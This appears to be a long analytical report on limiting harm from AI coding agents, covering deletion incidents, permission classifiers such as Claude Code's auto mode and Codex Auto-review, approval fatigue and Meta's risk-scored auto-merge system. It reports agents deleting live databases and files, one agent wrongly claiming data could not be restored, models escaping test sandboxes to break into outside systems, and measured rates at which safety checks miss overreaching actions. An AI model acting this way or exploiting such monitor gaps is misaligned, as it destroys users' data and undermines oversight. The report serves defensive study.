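The delay has confused some of Railway's customers. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), one customer asked staff to remove an old volume at once, and Railway replied automatically that nobody could shorten the 48-hour delay. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw a deleted volume still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake and look for a more forceful method, so the list should show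 clearly which volumes are awaiting deletion.

The shop could store its backups under a separate account with its own password, so that an agent with full control of production still couldn't change or delete them. A setting on that account could also prevent anyone, including administrators, from deleting a backup less than 30 days old. The drawback is that when customers ask the shop to erase their data, it will remain in the backups for up to a month.

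The shop also has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice an error. If it keeps them for 14 days and the first complaint about English letters arrives after three weeks, every remaining backup contains the wrong languages. Restoring a nightly backup loses up to a day of orders, half a day on average. Resend's first restoration failed because staff chose the wrong backup, which is a good reason to practise restoring backups before an emergency.

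These layers multiply the protection only if they fail independently. At PocketOS, one token opened staging, production and the backups that customers could see, so three apparent layers amounted to one. The shop can check for this by listing every password and token the agent might find and what each one opens. It can then log in with the agent's account and try to delete a harmless test table in production, which should fail if the boundary works.

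### Other deletions

| Incident | Layer that failed | Layer that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Permissions, since a token for web addresses could delete databases | A token for staging only |
| Replit, July 2025 | Separation, since the agent worked on the live database | A separate development database |
| Shadow database, July 2026 | Credentials, since the agent had the live database's password | A test database with its own password |
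| 48,000 files | Probably separation, since the agent could delete the developer's own files | A sandbox with only a copy of the project |

Madden's list of such accidents begins with an agent that wiped a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The best-known case happened at Replit, a service that builds software from chat messages. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying the service out and had told the agent about the freeze. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried and succeeded. The freeze had existed only as an instruction, with no automatic separation between development and live databases to back it up. Replit responded by adding that separation.

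The developer whose live database served as a shadow database in July 2026 had connected the agent directly to it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent also had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The accident happened within about ten minutes. Prisma began rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of migrations, so the tables for blog posts and access keys, which that set didn't include, disappeared. The site also lost user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Backups restored only part of the data, and the developer rebuilt much of the rest from other sources.

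In this case the agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it was to blame. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to carry on after a mistake and sometimes make it worse, so behaviour evidently varies. An honest report lets the repair start sooner, but here it did not restore any tables. Antipov puts much of the blame on the access the developer had granted, and recommends a separate test database and read-only access by default.

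Agents also delete files on developers' own computers. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At that rate, a developer who took five seconds to react would lose about 2,300 files, so watching the agent work is poor protection. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's files, for a temporary backup and erased it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Another developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. An agent can delete only what its account can delete, so a sandbox without access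 to the home directory would have protected both developers. Such a sandbox is less convenient because the developer has to copy files in and out.

### What firms do

The best evidence on how firms constrain agents in practice is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into production or pilot use. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use.

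In the interviews, one team's agent investigates faults in production but has read-only access, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. The same team hides its production systems behind a simplified interface that offers the agent only certain operations. Three other teams let agents write changes in a sandbox, where fixed rules check the results before anything reaches production. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it.

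That last arrangement is convenient, and it stops a junior employee from using the agent to see the payroll. It would not have protected PocketOS if the user was the founder, who could delete everything. An agent usually needs far less access than the person who gives it work.

The survey also asked how many steps agents take before a person intervenes. Of the 60 systems with an answer, 68% took at most ten (the paper's main text has "fewer than 10"), and 47% took fewer than five. In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox with rigorous automated checks.

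A limit on steps helps against errors that build up gradually, but it is not a boundary in the sense used here, since deleting the PocketOS volume took only one request. The limit also interrupts coding work. The shop's 50-action migration would stop four times for human review. These interruptions may be why teams that use coding agents often rely on sandboxes instead.

The figures are also old for this field, and the sample leans towards the researchers' professional contacts. Most of the systems were not coding agents, and finance was among the most common uses. Pan and colleagues present their findings as evidence of how teams think rather than as fixed percentages. The teams put quality ahead of security and relied on design choices such as read-only access for security. This is a little worrying because 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, which read-only access does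 not protect.

### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of environments meant to contain them and broke into other organisations' systems. All of them were taking cybersecurity tests, in which the task is to find and exploit weaknesses, and they ran without some of the safeguards that released models have.

OpenAI disclosed the first case in July. Its models had bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In August, OpenAI described it as a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet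 access and more monitoring.

Anthropic then examined 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). This time the models did not have to get past a barrier to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed the intrusions.

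Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a team that ran 299 trials would have had a 98.7% chance of seeing nothing wrong, so a test of normal size can miss a serious failure. The rate is weak evidence about ordinary programming, where nobody asks the agent to attack anything.

The instructions in these tests falsely told Claude that it had no internet access. This probably did harm, since the models often treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly listed which systems it could attack. Written rules can therefore reduce risk, but telling an agent about a boundary that doesn't exist may be worse than not mentioning one.

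Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. It revised that view in September, after finding a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic (2026) now concludes that the models reasoned in a biased way, dismissing signs that the systems were real, and were reckless in pursuing their task. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended. In the OpenAI case, however, the environment was isolated and the models got past the isolation. A boundary around a highly capable agent therefore also needs monitoring.

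Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behavior in the OpenAI incident and published their report in August, on the same day as OpenAI's. For its own incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its test records and staff, initially for eight weeks.

Newer Claude models cross boundaries less often in tests. Anthropic simulated parts of the incidents, including an exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind one of the real incidents, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

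Those rates come from exercises in which the agent's job was to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, so the shop's agent would probably misuse a stray production password much less often. But the shop would still do better to find and delete the password.

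## Deciding which actions need approval

With the stray password gone, the shop's agent still needs enough access to do its job. It edits code, runs scripts, downloads packages and sends changes to the shared code store, and any of these can do damage. For each kind of action within the agent's reach, the shop can always allow it, let an automated check decide, ask a person, or always refuse. The choice depends mainly on how much harm the action could do and whether anyone could undo it:

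| | The shop can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Always allow, e.g. editing a file in the project | Automated check, e.g. posting a comment that a colleague will read |
| Serious harm | Ask a person, e.g. running a migration on the live database after a fresh backup | Always refuse, e.g. deleting the customer records or their backups |

Refusing an action prevents only the agent from doing it. If a customer asks the shop to erase their data, an employee can still do that by hand.

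A command alone often doesn't show whether it needs approval, because its effect depends on what it runs against. Fixed rules work for actions that are always safe or never acceptable. An automated check is most useful for the many other actions, where a person or program has to look at the target and at what the user asked for.

### Three tiers in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before most commands and edits. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on nearly all accounts.

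Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three tiers:

1. Claude Code allows actions that only read, such as searching files, along with anything the user has specifically pre-approved. It suspends pre-approvals broad enough to let any program run.
2. It allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits through version control, which keeps the earlier versions.
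3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Users can set their own rules that are checked before these tiers, so that some actions always need a person's approval and others never run. Anthropic notes that the Claude Code program enforces these rules, not the model. A prohibition typed into the conversation is weaker because, although the classifier respects it, Claude Code may drop the message containing it when shortening the history of a long session.

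The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or tool outputs, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Leaving these out can also remove the information needed to identify what a command refers to. For example, if the agent tries to cancel job 4127, the job's owner may appear only in a tool's output.

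Anthropic's classifier blocks some actions whatever the user says, and blocks others unless the user asks for that exact action. By default, production deployments and migrations are in the second group. A user can authorise the agent to overwrite shared history by asking it to do so on a named branch, but not by asking it to tidy up the repository. The shop's agent therefore couldn't run a migration on the live database in auto mode unless a developer had asked for that particular migration.

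When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What the second stage changes

The classifier has two stages. The first answers yes or no without any reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it would allow the action, the action runs. If it would block, a second stage reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. The second stage can only reverse blocks, so it can lower the false positive rate but can only raise the false negative rate. Anthropic measured both effects:

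| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the second from 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted.

To see what these rates mean in practice, take 10,000 actions, about a month's work for the shop's agent, and assume that 10 of them are dangerous:

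10 × 83% = about 8 dangerous actions caught

10 × 17% = about 2 dangerous actions let through

9,990 × 0.4% = about 40 harmless actions blocked

With both stages running, only one block in six stops a dangerous action. The first stage alone would catch about one more dangerous action but block about 850 harmless ones. A session would then reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 230 actions instead of about 4,100, and the user would soon be answering prompts again. By the break-even rule, the extra false alarms would still be worth it if a missed action did more harm than about 780 of them. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, so the stricter first stage alone might be better where a mistake would be very harmful.

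The 17% is a rough figure because it corresponds to only nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. If the shop has 10 dangerous actions a month, an average of about one to three would get through. The cases may also be atypical, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. If those are also harder for the classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher. The classifier was also running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was measured, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

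Even taking the 17% miss rate at face value, the automated check reduces the number of dangerous actions by a factor of about six, or between three and eleven given the uncertainty. The shop needed a factor of 24 to stay within its cap on losing customer records, so deleting those records belongs under "always refuse" and not with the automated check.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user had said something that sounded like permission, or had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier didn't check whether this covered the action in question. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

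### Approval by habit

An alternative is to ask a person to approve every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because if only 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything, but they can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger.

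An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of the table follows:

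| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the second reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. A second review adds little if the reviewer approves nearly everything.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But fatigue can't be the main reason they approved so many, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose. A developer whose own unsaved work is at stake would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% is probably too low for that situation.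 On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

Other researchers have found similar problems outside Anthropic's tests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of accidents with files and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust.

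*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. With experience, people may shift from checking each command to watching the direction of the work, which is probably a better use of their time.

Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, according to Anthropic. For the users who had turned them off, auto mode is a large improvement, even though its check misses 17% of dangerous actions. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

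### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade each one from 0 to 10 for harm:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible, confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
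| 7 | Serious enough to affect production | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible and company-wide | Leaking a company's entire source code |

A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did harm with a severity of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

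These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the overall rates would be 63 harmful sessions per million for manual approval and 72 for auto mode, so auto mode would have the higher rate, not the lower one. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure. Manual sessions therefore probably include more work that could cause harm at level 7. The comparison is still useful because it covers real projects. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but the comparison can't show how much of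 it auto mode caused.

The same announcement reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of that result. The other results need it just as much, because Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran or commissioned all these tests.

### The 81% result

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, reported a much worse figure. It gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, clean up files and delete code branches. Each request made the user's goal clear but left something vague, such as which files to delete. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that overreached (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

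Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode allowed 115 of 142 overreaching actions and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones.

Part of the problem was that more than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project, which belong to the second tier. Edits in that tier skip review on the assumption that developers can undo them. This holds for source code, but a file in the project folder may also control something outside it.

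The classifier did little better on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the overreaching ones and 31.9% of the legitimate ones, so on these tasks it was no better than chance at telling the two apart.

### How 17% and 81% can both be right

A miss rate is an average over whatever dangerous actions the testers collected. To take invented figures, a check might miss 10% of actions that are plainly dangerous and 80% of those that are wrong only because of a rule nobody has told it. If one dangerous action in ten is of the second kind, the overall miss rate is

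0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%

If all of them are, the miss rate is 80%, although the check hasn't changed. Ji and colleagues similarly attribute the gap in their own result to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction".

A later study supports this explanation. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The agents' checks approved 54% of the overreaching actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. These figures include only actions that reached a check, so Claude Code's 54% should be compared with the earlier 70.3%, not with 81.0%. The 54% is also based on just 24 actions. When the researchers repeated those decisions, the number of misses varied between 10 and 16, so the result doesn't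 establish that auto mode had improved.

Across the three products, 132 of the 143 overreaching actions broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned ownership. A new employee might well have made the same mistake with the same request.

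Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and asked the checks to judge the same actions again:

| | Overreaching actions missed, before and after | Legitimate actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

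Making a check stricter normally reduces misses but causes more false alarms. The extra sentence reduced both because it supplied information the check had lacked. Switching to a more powerful model didn't reduce both. For Claude Code, a more powerful model cut misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage. Claude Code blocks the action when that happens, so many more legitimate actions were blocked too.

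The sentence helped the agents even more than the checks. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none attempted to overreach in any of the 384 runs.

The researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so each was complete and correct. The study didn't test partial or mistaken instructions, and a developer in a hurry will leave things out. Even so, "delete the old test databases that I created, and nothing in staging" takes only a few seconds longer to type than "delete the old test databases". The shop could also read a hundred of its past requests and count how many name their targets. If most do, a figure near 17% is more relevant, and if most are vague, the shop should plan for a much higher one.

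### OpenAI's settings

OpenAI's Codex emphasizes the sandbox: the agent can act freely inside it and needs approval only to leave it. OpenAI offers three approval policies: ask before any command that isn't on a trusted list, ask only when the agent needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. The user answers these requests by default, but a separate setting can assign them to a second agent, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes.

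| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Is the automated check the default? | Yes | No, the user answers |
| What the check reviews | Most commands, and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or its rules |
| What the check reads | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Those, plus the agent's messages and tool output |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

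*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, who therefore had to answer 3 questions instead of 720.

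In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached, and missed the other 9.7%. Anthropic's miss rate of 17% came from real sessions, so comparing the two rates doesn't show which check is better. With a newer reviewer model, Codex missed 93% of overreaching actions in the test by Yang and colleagues.

That test showed that authorisation and reversibility are difficult to weigh together. When the scope was stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 overreaching actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always noting that the action was reversible or limited in scope. Approving an action on those grounds would be reasonable for a scratch file in the shop's sandbox, but less so for cancelling a colleague's job, which the colleague can restart but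 would not have wanted cancelled.

OpenAI suggests asking for approval by default for most tasks, whereas Anthropic starts users in auto mode. The sandbox makes OpenAI's advice more practical, since it removes about 93% of the possible questions in the example. But the remaining 720 questions a month still come to about 36 per working day, and Anthropic's testers were already catching very little after 50. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox, for instance by adding a folder that the agent often uses.

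### Asking a person less often

If the shop asked a developer to approve each of the 10,000 actions its agent takes in a month, at ten seconds each, the answers would take 28 hours and most would be worthless. Asking about 20 actions would leave time to examine each one properly.

The companies in Vorwerck's article have each picked out a few actions in this way. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block recursive deletion (deleting a folder and everything in it) outright. One of them switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each comment before it is posted. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their examples show what sensible settings look like but not how well those settings work.

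An approval prompt usually shows a command, and the person has to work out its effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper, which runs the command first and asks for approval afterwards. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with the network turned off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. An AI approver then compares this report with the user's request, and Caper restores the snapshot unless the approver accepts the changes.

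The researchers give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In a project with a faulty settings file, the same command deletes the source code. An approver that sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

With Caper, 6.7% of 682 tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Claude Code's auto mode was one of the six, but the researchers used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its users may get different results. On a second set of tasks, Caper blocked only 1.0% of harmless commands that looked identical to harmful ones.

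Trying an action in a snapshot first keeps it reversible until someone approves it, which moves it from the right-hand column of the first table to the left-hand column. This works only for effects inside the snapshot. Restoring the snapshot can't undo an email or a payment, so Caper blocks the connection and reports the attempt.

The shop could apply the same idea by running its migration on a copy of the production database and showing the developer the result. A prompt that reads "sets the preferred language of 500,000 customers to English, and of 0 customers to anything else" would give even a tired developer a fair chance of noticing the mistake, whereas a developer would learn almost nothing from one that reads "run update_customers".

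## Deciding which code changes can be merged without human review

Approval prompts cover an agent's actions while it works. Its finished change then waits in a pull request until somebody reviews it, and reviewing 1,000 changes a month would take the shop 250 hours. Many teams now merge some changes without human review. To do that safely, they have to predict which changes are unlikely to do harm.

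### How a risk score sorts changes

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident in production. Meta developed its Diff Risk Score for periods such as Black Friday, when it used to freeze its code. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier approach in which experts listed risky folders and Meta blocked every change to them, including harmless edits to comments. Meta later trained models on 855,282 past changes, 1,981 of which had caused a serious incident. The best was a language model given each change's title, test plan and code. Meta reports that during one sensitive period in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on production.

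The score puts changes in order of risk, and the team decides where to draw the line. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 changes in 10,000 cause an incident (an invented rate), that works out as

60 incidents in 1,000 flagged changes = 6%

40 incidents in 9,000 unflagged changes = 0.44%

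6% / 0.44% = 13.5

A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whatever the overall incident rate. But in this example, 94% of flagged changes are harmless, and 40% of incidents come from unflagged changes.

Requiring review for more changes prevents more incidents but takes more of reviewers' time. Abreu and colleagues tested their best model on 181,052 later changes, which caused 305 incidents. Meta's engineers normally review every change, so most of these incidents came from changes that a reviewer had already approved. The last column of the table below therefore gives the cost of preventing one more incident with a second review, again assuming that each review costs $15 and catches half of the remaining faults.

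| Changes, ranked by score | Number of changes | Incidents | Changes per incident | Cost of preventing one incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,053 | 80 | 113 | $3,400 |
| Next 5% | 9,053 | 49 | 184 | $5,500 |
| Next 40% | 72,421 | 141 | 514 | $15,400 |
| Safest 50% | 90,526 | 35 | 2,581 | $77,400 |

A second review pays for itself only on the riskiest 10% of changes if an incident costs $10,000, but at every risk level in the table if an incident costs $100,000.

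The table counts every incident equally, and the score predicts whether a change will cause an incident, not how severe it will be. Of the 305 incidents, 35 came from the half of changes rated safest. The shop should therefore have a person review any migration of customer records, whatever its score.

Another problem arises when a team stops reviewing changes. Meta's model was trained on changes that people had reviewed, so it learned which faults get past reviewers. If reviewers reliably catch a certain kind of fault, changes prone to it will look safe in the records but may not be safe without review.

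Asking a general-purpose AI model to rate each change is easier than training a dedicated model, but it may raise many more false alarms. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 2,980 changes at Amazon's Prime Video, 149 of which had caused incidents. A small model trained on 28 measurements of each change caught 79% of the risky ones, and 93% of its flags were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given six labelled examples, caught 78%, but only 16% of its flags were correct. At these rates, each would catch about 117 of the 149, with roughly 10 false alarms from the trained model and more than 600 from Claude. Newer general-purpose models may do better. The trained model's figures may also be too high, because cross-validation can train a model on later changes and test it on earlier ones, whereas Meta tested only on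 later changes.

Kurup and colleagues also found that the complexity of the code predicted incidents much better than the number of lines changed. Their results barely changed when they left out every measurement of size. A rule that lets through any change under 20 lines would therefore be a poor substitute for a score.

### Meta's RADAR

Meta now uses its score to decide which code changes can be merged without human review. In a year, the average change by a human developer roughly doubled in length and developers made 51% more changes each, with agents responsible for over 80% of that increase. Reviewers fell behind, so RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) handles the low-risk changes for them.

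Many of Meta's agent-written changes come from "runbooks", prompts that someone has written in advance for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A change from a runbook goes through six stages:

1. RADAR checks the runbook's record over the past 60 days. It must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and merged a minimum number of changes.
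2. It checks that the runbook is under its daily cap and not on a list of banned runbooks.
3. Fixed rules send some changes to a person regardless, including changes to open-source code and to code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley, a US law on financial reporting.
4. The change's risk score must be below the threshold for its source.
5. An AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each part into categories such as deleted dead code, added logging or new tests. It approves only if every part is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security weakness or a major restructuring sends the change to a person.
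6. The change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

The thresholds depend on the source:

| Who or what wrote the change | Which changes may skip review |
|---|---|
| A person | Safest 5% by default |
| Most automated sources that use AI | Safest 20% |
| Approved runbooks with a clean record | Safest 50% |
| A fixed script without AI | All, once someone has approved the script itself |

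People get the strictest limit, probably because a runbook repeats one narrow job, so its past changes are a good guide to its next one, while a developer's next change is harder to predict. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one organisation effectively ignores the score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

RADAR assesses a developer's change in two steps. If the change passes the first, the developer can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. The developer must belong to an on-call rotation, a team whose members take turns answering alarms. Developers can always choose to wait for a human reviewer instead.

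The daily caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook. If a runbook goes wrong in the morning and nobody notices until evening, the cap limits how many changes someone has to undo. The cap also affects how much evidence a clean record provides. A runbook that makes 10 changes a day makes 600 in 60 days. If none causes an incident, the rule of 3/*n* only supports an incident rate below 0.5%. That bound is three times the average in Meta's 2024 test. At 2,000 changes a day, the same record would support a rate below 1 in 40,000.

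Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and had a fiftieth of the incident rate. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. If they mean that other changes took 330% longer, the reduction was about 77%.

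### What happened when Meta relaxed the threshold

Meta raised the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR then approved 60.3% of eligible changes, and they conclude that the move increased automation "without degrading safety". But they don't give the earlier approval rate, so readers can't tell how much automation increased.

The safety claim is even weaker. Relaxing the threshold adds only the changes that rank between 25% and 50%, so its safety depends on the incident rate in that band. The paper gives one rate for all 535,290 changes, combining those from before and after the threshold moved. For example, if RADAR had reviewed 400,000 changes before the move with 4 incidents, and 135,000 after it with 10, the incident rate would have risen more than sevenfold, but the overall rate would still look very low, at about 1 in 38,000.

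Adams and colleagues acknowledge many of the problems in their section on threats to validity. Other rules and models changed at about the same time as the threshold, and nobody assigned code changes to RADAR at random. Engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and when several changes merge close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem. Meta also has extensive automated tests and staged rollouts, which a smaller company may lack.

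### What one fiftieth means

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so they should have a low incident rate with or without human review. In the 2024 test, the safest half of changes, ranked by score alone, had about an eighth of the incident rate of the other half. RADAR's other stages filter the changes further, and a change that only deletes unused code is very unlikely to bring down a service.

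The comparison can't show whether dropping human review led to more incidents. If reviewers would have prevented half of the incidents that RADAR's changes caused, then dropping review doubled the incident rate for those changes, from 1/100 to 1/50 of the rate elsewhere. The published result would still be 1/50, because it doesn't include what the rate would have been with review.

The rate also covers every change RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge itself. Many of those presumably went to human reviewers. If all the incidents came from the changes RADAR merged, their rate would be about one thirty-first.

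The most relevant evidence is in a footnote. Experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Whether a reviewer would have caught an incident is the right question, but the experts answered it with hindsight, and the paper doesn't say how many incidents there were. A fiftieth of the average incident rate in Meta's 2024 test would be about 18 incidents among 535,290 changes. Even if reviewers would have missed all 18, the true share of such incidents they could catch might be as high as 15%.

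Meta could answer the question directly by sending a random sample of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and comparing the results with those for the other approved changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe a similar trial that Meta ran on high-risk changes. For five weeks, Meta took the riskiest 5% of changes, 15,794 in all, and randomly gave half of them an extra reviewer and a warning before merging. In that half, reviewers made 6% more comments, developers abandoned 13% more changes, and 10% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold, while reviews took 0.45% longer.

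These measures are all indirect. For example, developers might lower a change's score without making it safer. The trial didn't count incidents, and at the 2024 rate each half of the trial would have had about 70, enough to detect a 50% drop but not a 10% drop.

### Vercel's trial

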